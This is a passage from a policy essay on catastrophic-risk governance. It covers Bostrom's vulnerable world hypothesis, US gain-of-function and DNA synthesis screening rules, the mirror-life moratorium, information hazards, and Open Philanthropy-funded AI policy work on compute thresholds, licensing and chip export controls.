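Much of this disagreement depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. If it can, a free society that invents quickly will tend to get safer, and the freedom tag would sacrifice liberty for nothing. But if a cheap weapon with no defence against it is possible, a society that invents freely will sooner or later invent it. No one knows which is true, and the answer may differ between technologies.

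### Who decides

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, both existential risk researchers, raised a different problem in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the field's influential work rests on a "techno-utopian approach", a mixture of transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism that adds up the welfare of everyone who might ever live. Few people hold all of these views. If a small, unrepresentative group decides what counts as a catastrophe, its values will also shape which remedies look reasonable, although the risks and remedies affect everyone. Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to separate the study of extinction from this vision of the future, draw on a wider range of people and methods, and give the public a say in how much risk to accept.

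The 2002 paper fits their description well. Bostrom counts the failure to reach a posthuman civilisation as an existential disaster, so his definition rules out a permanent end to technological progress before anyone has compared its drawbacks with those of the alternatives. Someone who does not want to become posthuman would have no reason to rule it out, and might well prefer Joy's relinquishment to wearing a surveillance camera around the neck.

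The 2019 paper is less vulnerable to this criticism. Its standard of devastation counts deaths and lost output, which people of nearly any outlook want to avoid, and Bostrom wants preventive policing only for acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. Yet he sets a much lower standard for how the world acquires these powers. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would in theory suffice, and that the means need not be fully legitimate. Cremer and Kemp's question about who decides applies here. But a more democratic process would not remove the underlying danger, because even if voters refused the surveillance and were right about its harms, someone could still invent a black-ball technology.

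Bostrom's main defence is that he is analysing these measures, not simply recommending them. He argues that the possibility of a black ball is one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. Whether the measures would be desirable overall depends on other considerations, which he leaves aside. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because they are already well known, and warns readers not to take his silence as a sign that they are weak. Critics who describe him as an advocate of the freedom tag therefore go too far. However, he leaves most of these qualifications out of the summary for policymakers at the start of the paper, where he writes that a general capacity to deal with black balls that put mass destruction within anyone's reach would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

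Bostrom's practical advice is far more modest. He suggests starting with the fields where a black ball seems most likely. For biotechnology, he proposes measures such as tracking key materials and equipment, checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories, and making suppliers verify who their customers are. These measures would protect against only some of the dangers, and perhaps only for a while, but a government could adopt them without first deciding whether the world is vulnerable.

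## Biotechnology: rules for dangerous research and DNA synthesis

Biosecurity specialists had been arguing since the early 2000s about the checks on laboratories and customers that Bostrom suggested in 2019. By then the United States had rules on which dangerous experiments the government would fund, and guidelines for companies that sell custom-made DNA. The two communities joined both debates late and brought money and staff more than new ideas. They joined the debate about mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody has yet made, at a much earlier stage.

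### Which experiments to fund

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic and which changes surveillance teams should look for. Experiments that give a pathogen a new or stronger ability are called "gain-of-function" research. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out details of the experiments. The researchers stopped work for about a year. In March 2012 the board read revised manuscripts and changed its mind, and both journals published the papers.

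The same month, the government told its agencies to review the research they funded that involved any of seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses.

In 2014, Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Tom Inglesby, who ran the Center for Health Security, used past records to estimate a 0.2% chance of an accidental infection per high-containment laboratory per year. If 5% to 60% of such infections with a highly transmissible flu strain spread widely, the risk of a pandemic is about 0.01% to 0.1% for each year that one laboratory does this work. They multiplied this risk by the deaths a flu pandemic might cause and got between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.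 Fouchier replied that general accident records did not describe his laboratory, and calculated that it would cause a pandemic about once in 33 billion years. Accepting his figure requires great confidence that the precautions will work as designed, which the accidents of 2014 gave reason to doubt. But the upper end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range also depends on a pandemic far deadlier than any flu on record.

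The government lifted the pause in December 2017. From then on, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had to review proposed research before funding it if the work was likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. Reviewers asked whether a safer method could answer the same question and whether the benefits justified the risk. The rule exempted surveillance and vaccine development. It relied on the funding agency to refer proposals, and only a handful reached the reviewers.

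COVID-19, and the suspicion that it had started in a Chinese laboratory that had received American money, turned a dispute among specialists into a partisan one. In May 2024 the Biden administration combined the earlier rules into a single policy for all federal funders. The policy made scientists and their universities responsible for the first check for risky projects, and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

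The White House approved the replacement policy on 20 July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the preparedness office at HHS. The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for certain international projects. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the gain-of-function ban covers any biological agent, whereas earlier rules applied mainly to listed agents. It applies to projects that seek or risk one of several outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, and that could seriously harm society. Universities must check every life-science project against these criteria. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November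 2026, to issue guidance.

The ban is not absolute. A project that may fall under the definition can still receive funding after a risk-benefit analysis and a review by an independent outside body. How strict the policy is in practice will depend largely on who sits on that body and how they interpret "significant negative societal consequences".

The American Society for Microbiology warned that the restrictions could weaken the response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Specialists in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) had the same worry. The government replies that the policy does not prohibit work on vaccines and other medical countermeasures. That should reassure a company developing a vaccine against a known virus, but it is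 less help to a virologist who wants to learn which animal viruses could spread among people, because the experiment needed to find out may itself produce an outcome on the list.

### Checking the order and the customer

A laboratory that needs a gene can send its sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. Screening adds two checks before the company ships the DNA. Software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and a specialist examines any close matches. The company also verifies the customer's identity and whether they have a legitimate use for the order. It can refuse a suspicious order and report it to the authorities. Policymakers like to intervene at this stage because a sequence on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody turns it into a molecule.

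*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the idea of screening DNA orders to the years after 2002, when scientists in New York State made poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially supplied DNA. In 2004 the Harvard biologist George Church proposed that companies screen all orders and that a clearing house look for related orders placed with different suppliers. Two years later a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a short piece of smallpox DNA, chosen to be as harmless as possible, and had it delivered to a house in London. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) responded that December by proposing most of today's programme, with common standards for screening and government research funding tied to the use of suppliers that complied.

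The government chose voluntary guidance instead, and published it in 2010. Officials could update guidance as the science changed and would not need to set up a regulator. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, made the same case for "soft" governance because regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change.

Many large companies did screen, and five of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to share a common protocol. But Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told KPBS (2019) that the price of genes kept falling while the cost of screening stayed roughly the same, because a highly paid employee has to spend time on each near-match. A company that skips the checks can therefore undercut one that doesn't. A determined buyer can also keep looking for a supplier that doesn't screen, so screening by 90% of suppliers reduces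 the danger by less than 90%. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them, which showed that even companies that screened could miss dangerous orders.

In April 2024 the White House did what NSABB had recommended in 2006. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the president's science office (OSTP), required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes its two stages. From 26 April 2025, suppliers would check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. From October 2026, they would check sequences of at least 50 nucleotides and look for sets of short orders that a customer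 could join together.

The first stage was nine days old when Trump's order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They took until 5 November 2026, which was 15 months past the deadline. Under the new policy, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it, researchers with federal life-science money may buy only from certified suppliers. These must:

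- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify their customers and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

New benchtop machines, which print DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it. NIST will also test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders through their screening, whereas the 2024 framework largely relied on suppliers' own assurances. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

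Biosecurity specialists welcomed the rule but had reservations, according to *The United States Issues New Rules for Synthetic DNA* (Wang, 2026), which summarizes reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT pointed out that an attacker might still split an order into pieces too short for the rule to cover and buy them from several suppliers. Gronvall noted that the rule does not apply to benchtop machines already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part.

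The policy also leaves out anyone who does not take federal money. By one estimate, private money funds about a quarter of US research on human pathogens. Only Congress can close this gap for good. In January 2026, senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, which would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows it still in committee. A third bill, H.R. 3029, would have NIST develop voluntary standards, which the House Science Committee recommends as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation". Any bill Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and NTI is already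 aiming for a combined bill in the next Congress.

The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that companies could face fines of up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue, and that observers expect the law in 2027. EU ministers have agreed a position on an accompanying directive about genetically modified microorganisms (ESWI, *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive*), but the screening duties are in a separate regulation. For Britain, Mehta and Hopkins list only voluntary guidance from October 2024. China has no national rule, though some of its largest suppliers have joined the industry consortium and say they screen.

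National rules have some effect abroad, because American buyers make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA and foreign companies that want their business have to comply. Mehta and Hopkins think this could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders. That figure probably overstates the benefit, because an attacker would order from a supplier the rules don't reach.

Large American suppliers support mandatory screening, which is a reason for suspicion because rules with high fixed costs favour big companies. Mehta and Hopkins warn of regulatory capture, meaning that rules come to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replies that the market is competitive and fragmented, that cheap screening tools exist, and that regulators can adapt the standards to different kinds of business.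 But cheap software solves only part of the problem, because the expense Gronvall described comes from specialists who investigate near-matches. A small supplier has fewer orders over which to spread their salaries, so shared investigation services would help more than free software alone.

### What the two communities added

None of the main ideas in these policies came from effective altruism. NSABB proposed the funding condition five years before the movement had a name. D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, founded the predecessor of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in 1998, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) was founded in 2001. Lipsitch and Inglesby published their expected-death calculation, which looks like an effective altruist's work, more than two years before Open Philanthropy made its first large grant to Inglesby's centre.

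That grant, made in early 2017, was worth $16 million, and another $19.5 million followed in 2019. Open Philanthropy also gave $6 million to NTI's biosecurity programme and, in 2023, more than $15 million to RAND for work on both AI and biosecurity. The grants let established experts work on the worst pandemics, a subject that received little money from other funders. Sam Bankman-Fried's money also paid for lobbying on pandemics until his cryptocurrency company collapsed in 2022.

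Newer organisations have closer ties to the communities. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) grew out of NTI's work and gives away screening software, as *Closing the implementation gap* describes. SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded, monitors wastewater for new pathogens and tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. In London, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advises the British government on biological risk. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the aims of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity non-profit. By 2030, Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also acknowledges that new laboratory methods and AI agents are weakening current screening, and says it would give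 screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

Mehta and Hopkins count 3 federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, and 18 since 2022. Their count includes letters, strategy papers and a press release, and they work at a centre that the communities fund, but federal activity did increase. The timing fits the growth in grants, but also the pandemic and the alarm about AI after ChatGPT. The 2024 framework came out of Biden's executive order on AI, and the White House presented it as a way to manage AI risks. It seems fair to credit the communities with the tools, the tests and some of the staff that made an old proposal ready when politicians wanted one, but there is little evidence that they created the political demand.

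### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth uses only one form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody can make one yet, but some biologists had hoped to try. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, took part in a project towards a mirror cell with a 2019 grant from the US National Science Foundation.

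In December 2024 Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria, could be catastrophic. The immune systems of people, animals and plants recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, and might fail to respond to reversed ones. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to control mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium that escaped could therefore spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in many species. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article. The scientists thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and argued that nobody should create them unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe. They also argued that funders should refuse to pay for attempts to create them.

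Church, Endy, Esvelt and Inglesby were among the authors, so the paper represented both the established biosecurity field and the newer one. It also had authors from immunology and plant disease who had no stake in either field. Open Philanthropy helped fund this work and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that has continued the discussion. Critics can fairly say that a funder that already believed strongly in extinction risks helped to find another one. But Adamala and others were arguing against their own research plans, which is better evidence of sincerity than most warnings come with, and they published their reasoning for others to check.

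Scientists met to discuss the warning in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on making mirror cells. Most of the disagreement has been about where research should stop. Individual mirror molecules don't pose the same danger, and they could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, would make them much easier to produce, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Chemists who want the drugs don't want a ban that covers the ribosome. Others doubt that a mirror bacterium would find enough to eat, since it could not digest most natural nutrients. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", the paper that gave the warning, considered this and concluded that enough usable food exists.

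The restraint on mirror life is the clearest case of researchers giving up a technology before it exists. It is also the most extreme form of differential technological development, since it aims to delay the dangerous invention for good. Restraint has been unusually easy because no company sells mirror bacteria, very few laboratories could work towards them, and chemical synthesis can supply many of the useful molecules without a living cell. Joy's call to relinquish nanotechnology had none of these advantages, and neither does a proposal to stop developing AI. The restraint remains largely voluntary, though the American policy of July 2026 may be broad enough to stop federal funding for such work. It will be harder to maintain if a mirror cell ever becomes cheap to make.

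### Information hazards

The mirror life group's published warning also publicized a possible weapon. In 2011, Bostrom called this kind of problem an "information hazard", meaning a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The flu papers raised the same problem. NSABB first hoped to share the details only with people who had a legitimate need for them, but officials could not find a workable way to do this.

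Leaving the decision to each scientist has a predictable bias. Suppose that ten teams independently discover the same dangerous fact, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65,

or 65%, even though nearly every team judged correctly. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas called this the "unilateralist's curse", and suggested that people in such a position should defer more to the group. The cost is that the group may suppress something that ought to come out.

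Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the claims of a biosecurity organisation that asks for money or new laws on evidence it won't publish, a drawback Morland saw in the nuclear establishment. Open publication lets other scientists develop defences. The scientists who warned about mirror life discussed their fears privately first, then published them, partly because researchers who didn't know about the danger would otherwise have continued towards it. Their choice was easier than most because nobody could use the information for years. By contrast, someone might exploit a published flaw in today's DNA screening before suppliers fix it.

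Sentinel Bio wants "strategic ambiguity", so that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers might fill a dangerous order. This conflicts with accountability, because researchers need to know which suppliers are certified and voters need to know whether the system works. A public list of certified suppliers also helps an attacker identify the rest. NIST can keep the details of its tests confidential and publish only the results, but while screening remains optional for part of the market, even the results help an attacker find suppliers that don't screen. A law requiring every supplier to pass would remove this problem.

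## Washington: think tanks, fellowships and the control of computing power

DNA screening works because orders have to pass through a supplier. AI policy analysts in Washington looked for a similar checkpoint in AI development and settled on the chips that companies use to train models. Many of these analysts held posts funded by Open Philanthropy, the foundation that gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

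### How one funder built the expertise

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its first director was Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. Open Philanthropy explained its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected more frequent demands for government action as AI advanced, and wanted officials to have good advice by then. It also thought that national security officials were too concerned with technological superiority. A lead over rivals does not prevent accidents, and pursuing one can start an arms race. Matheny was respected by those officials and shared the funder's interest in doing as much good as possible per dollar.

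Among the risks listed on that page, Open Philanthropy worried that CSET might draw attention to AI and so bring about heavy government involvement, especially regulation, too early, which could do harm. Four years later, people at institutes Open Philanthropy funded were asking Congress to license AI developers.

CSET received more money in 2021, and put the new grant at $42 million and its total funding at over $100 million. The funder's list shows $8 million in January and $38.9 million in August, which gives about the same total. Other donors gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $3 million in 2022 for work on AI and cybersecurity.

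Matheny joined the Biden White House and in 2022 became chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a large research institute with long ties to the Pentagon. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million, to be spent at Matheny's discretion, for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), which brought the network wide attention, reports another $10 million that May for biosecurity. An undated Open Philanthropy page lists a biosecurity gift of $14 million.

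Further gifts came almost every year, according to grant pages such as Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Excluding biosecurity, the gifts on record between April 2023 and September 2025 total $42 million. They include $10 million over three years for Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities, according to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*. Most of the earlier gifts were again to be spent at Matheny's discretion, so the funder was backing him as much as any piece of research.

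Congress also needed staff who could judge what the think tanks wrote. In 2022 Open Philanthropy "effectively created", in Politico's words, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays specialists in AI and biotechnology to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay such salaries. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort. By October 2023 Horizon fellows were working for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, relied on most for AI legislation. Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology.

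Horizon's fellowship programme has grown quickly. *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, a Horizon Institute for Public Service job advertisement, reports more than 80 placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows in 2026. TechCongress, an older programme that also sends technologists to Capitol Hill, placed 15 in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*. Many Horizon fellows stay in government. When Founders Pledge, which advises donors, evaluated the programme in *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, everyone who had finished it was still in policy or public service. The more recent job advertisement gives the share as "a large majority".

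Horizon's donors are harder to trace than its fellows. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million of this. Another $17.4 million came through three large charities that pass on other people's donations, and the filings do not show whose. Horizon says it has many donors across the political spectrum, but an outsider can't confirm this for more than half of the money.

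Other groups opened after ChatGPT's release. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several that had opened within a few months. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received Open Philanthropy money through another think tank. The founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who had helped organise an effective altruist student group at Harvard, said he was funding the new organisation himself. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had anonymous donors from technology and finance. Its founder had been active in effective altruism but was trying to distance himself from the movement after Bankman-Fried's arrest.

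By then Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on the risks of advanced AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* counts over $205 million more since January 2024, and discloses that the foundation is Transformer's main funder. On 18 November 2025 the foundation renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and presented the change as a move towards serving many donors, who can now pay into funds that used to be its internal programmes (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna gave over $100 million in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 before the announcement. Effective altruist organisations keep their funding, according to *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*. The change makes the field less dependent on one couple, but pooling money can make it harder to tell who is paying for what.

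### Why computing power

Companies make an AI model out of data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Joy had feared the technologies of 2000 because people could build them from such information, without needing anything like uranium. The analysts argued that advanced AI does need a comparable physical input, namely compute.

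*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that governments can regulate AI through the chips used to train it. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that can draw as much electricity as a town. A seller can refuse to ship a chip, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm once it is public. Regulators can also count chips and the operations they perform. Very few companies can supply the chips: Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. A government with influence over those three firms can therefore affect who trains large models anywhere in the world.

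The comparison with uranium is limited because highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, while the chips that can train a dangerous model are also used for drug research and sorting photographs. The number of operations used to train a model does not show what the model can do. Sastry, Heim and colleagues themselves warn that crude controls could harm privacy, damage the economy and concentrate power.

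### What a threshold measures

A compute threshold makes a legal duty depend on the number of operations that went into training. For most language models a simple formula gives a good estimate:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

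The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The European Union and the United States both set computing thresholds to single out the most powerful models, but the two thresholds classify Llama 3.1, one of the best-known models, differently. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and Llama 3.1 used nearly four times that many. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 set the American threshold at 10^26 operations, and Llama 3.1 used little more than a third of that number.

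The American order required developers who used more than 10^26 operations to train a model to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order did not ban anything or make companies seek permission. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A month later xAI released Grok 3, which the research group Epoch AI estimated was the first released model known to have passed 10^26 operations. California legislators borrowed the 10^26 threshold for SB 1047.

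Even if the order had survived, its number would have needed constant revision. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training, the formula gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 and below both legal thresholds, yet in DeepSeek's own tests its model beat Meta's on most benchmarks. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10^24 three years later. Developers have also learned to get better answers by letting a finished model work on a question for longer, and this extra computing does not count as training.

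A fixed computing threshold can also become too strict. As companies spend more on each generation of models, a threshold that once covered a handful of models will cover dozens, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Defenders reply that the threshold is only a first filter to show regulators where to look, and that, unlike with a capability test, a company can calculate whether a model will exceed it before the model exists. Both the American order and the European law let officials change the threshold, but this answers the objection only if officials have the staff and political backing to keep updating it.

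### Licensing: a documented approach and no law

Licensing would require a company to get the government's permission before releasing a model, whereas reporting duties leave that decision to the company. Several people in the network wanted licensing in 2023. On 19 April Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. The aim was to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. He wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email to Politico and said the document was not yet final.

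In September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that would require companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. Matheny had already recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow who had come directly from OpenAI, and a spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the plan.

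Nobody has shown that Alstott's text, or the fellow, changed what the senators wrote. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called for licensing in May 2023 at a public hearing that Blumenthal chaired, so the senators could have picked up the idea there rather than from RAND. The network also had no common position on licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which has close ties to Open Philanthropy, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

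The framework never became law, and Congress has not passed a licensing scheme since. The episode shows that the analysts had access to lawmakers, but they did not get what they asked for.

### Export controls: a policy with many parents

Export controls got much further, partly because they didn't need a new act of Congress. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department used its existing powers to require companies to get a licence before selling China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them.

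Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* claims that the controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET. Its evidence is that White House officials in a position to shape the controls were CSET members or alumni, and had argued publicly for using export rules to slow China's progress in AI. This evidence has some weight, because people who had proposed a policy then held posts from which they could carry it out, but it doesn't establish that CSET directed the controls. The first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips and pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling China its best machines, and many officials who had never heard of effective altruism wanted to go further.

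The best-supported claim of influence on policy dates from October 2023. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an important executive action that he expected from the White House the following week. The administration tightened the chip rules that month, and Biden signed the AI order on the 30th. The head of a think tank has an interest in claiming credit, and "informed" could describe a large or small contribution. But Matheny was speaking to his own staff rather than to critics, and the dates fit.

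The evidence that a Horizon fellow influenced the GAIN AI Act is much weaker. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill in August 2025 to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. He had hosted a Horizon fellow, and his office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that the host decides what a fellow works on. A person close to Horizon said that the fellows disagree about export controls, and some have published essays against the apocalyptic view of AI. The Senate included the bill in its version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final act.

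Federal policy has since moved away from what most of these analysts wanted. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for such chips case by case. This shift would be hard to explain if the network had as much influence in Washington as its harshest critics say.

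Critics also say that such controls provoke China, an objection that applies no matter who thought of them. Supporters say that the controls keep the best chips away from the Chinese military and from developers who work under few safety rules. But trying to stay ahead also signals to a rival that it is in a race. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said weeks before the 2022 controls that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible". This is close to the attachment to superiority that Open Philanthropy had hoped CSET would correct. Chinese firms also adapted. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay just within the 2022 limits. The controls have probably raised the cost of building large models in China. It is much harder to say whether they have made an accident or a war less likely, even if they have left China with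 fewer chips.

### Conflict of interest and regulatory capture

Politico found many ties between Open Philanthropy and the companies that new rules would restrain. The foundation gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, a year after Altman had led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with its chief executive, her brother Dario. In September 2023 Matheny joined the trust that oversees Anthropic, and VentureBeat reported that he left at the end of that year.

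Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, concluded that congressional fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has an interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, asked for at least full disclosure. He compared Horizon to a supposedly independent foundation that used money from the pro-Israel lobby to place foreign policy staff.

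Open Philanthropy replied that its payment to OpenAI was a grant for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial stake in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Horizon and Open Philanthropy said they did not select fellows for their beliefs, although a document from August 2022 had said the programme would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks. The document also said that ideological diversity was welcome.

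These replies deal fairly well with the suspicion that somebody hoped to get rich. They are less convincing about friendship and shared assumptions, which can bias a person's judgement even when no money is involved. Stretton inaccurately describes the fellows as staff whom "the AI industry" had inserted into Congress, when a foundation paid them, but his rule would be sensible for any foundation with strong views. It would also have a drawback, because few people understand both AI and Congress. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, argues that without expert staff the offices would be vulnerable to corporate lobbyists.

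Some critics charge that the rules themselves would lead to regulatory capture. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, predicted that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, which would entrench their position. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy answered that rules for frontier models apply to the richest companies and exempt everyone who builds less powerful systems.

If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A start-up that can't afford this never reaches the threshold, so Levine is right about a reporting duty set at that level, and capture is a fairly weak objection to it. His argument is weaker for licences, where capture is a serious objection. The company most likely to challenge the leaders is one about to cross the threshold, and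 it would have to ask permission from officials whom the leaders had been advising for years. A fixed threshold also reaches smaller firms as the cost of computing falls.

### The distraction objection

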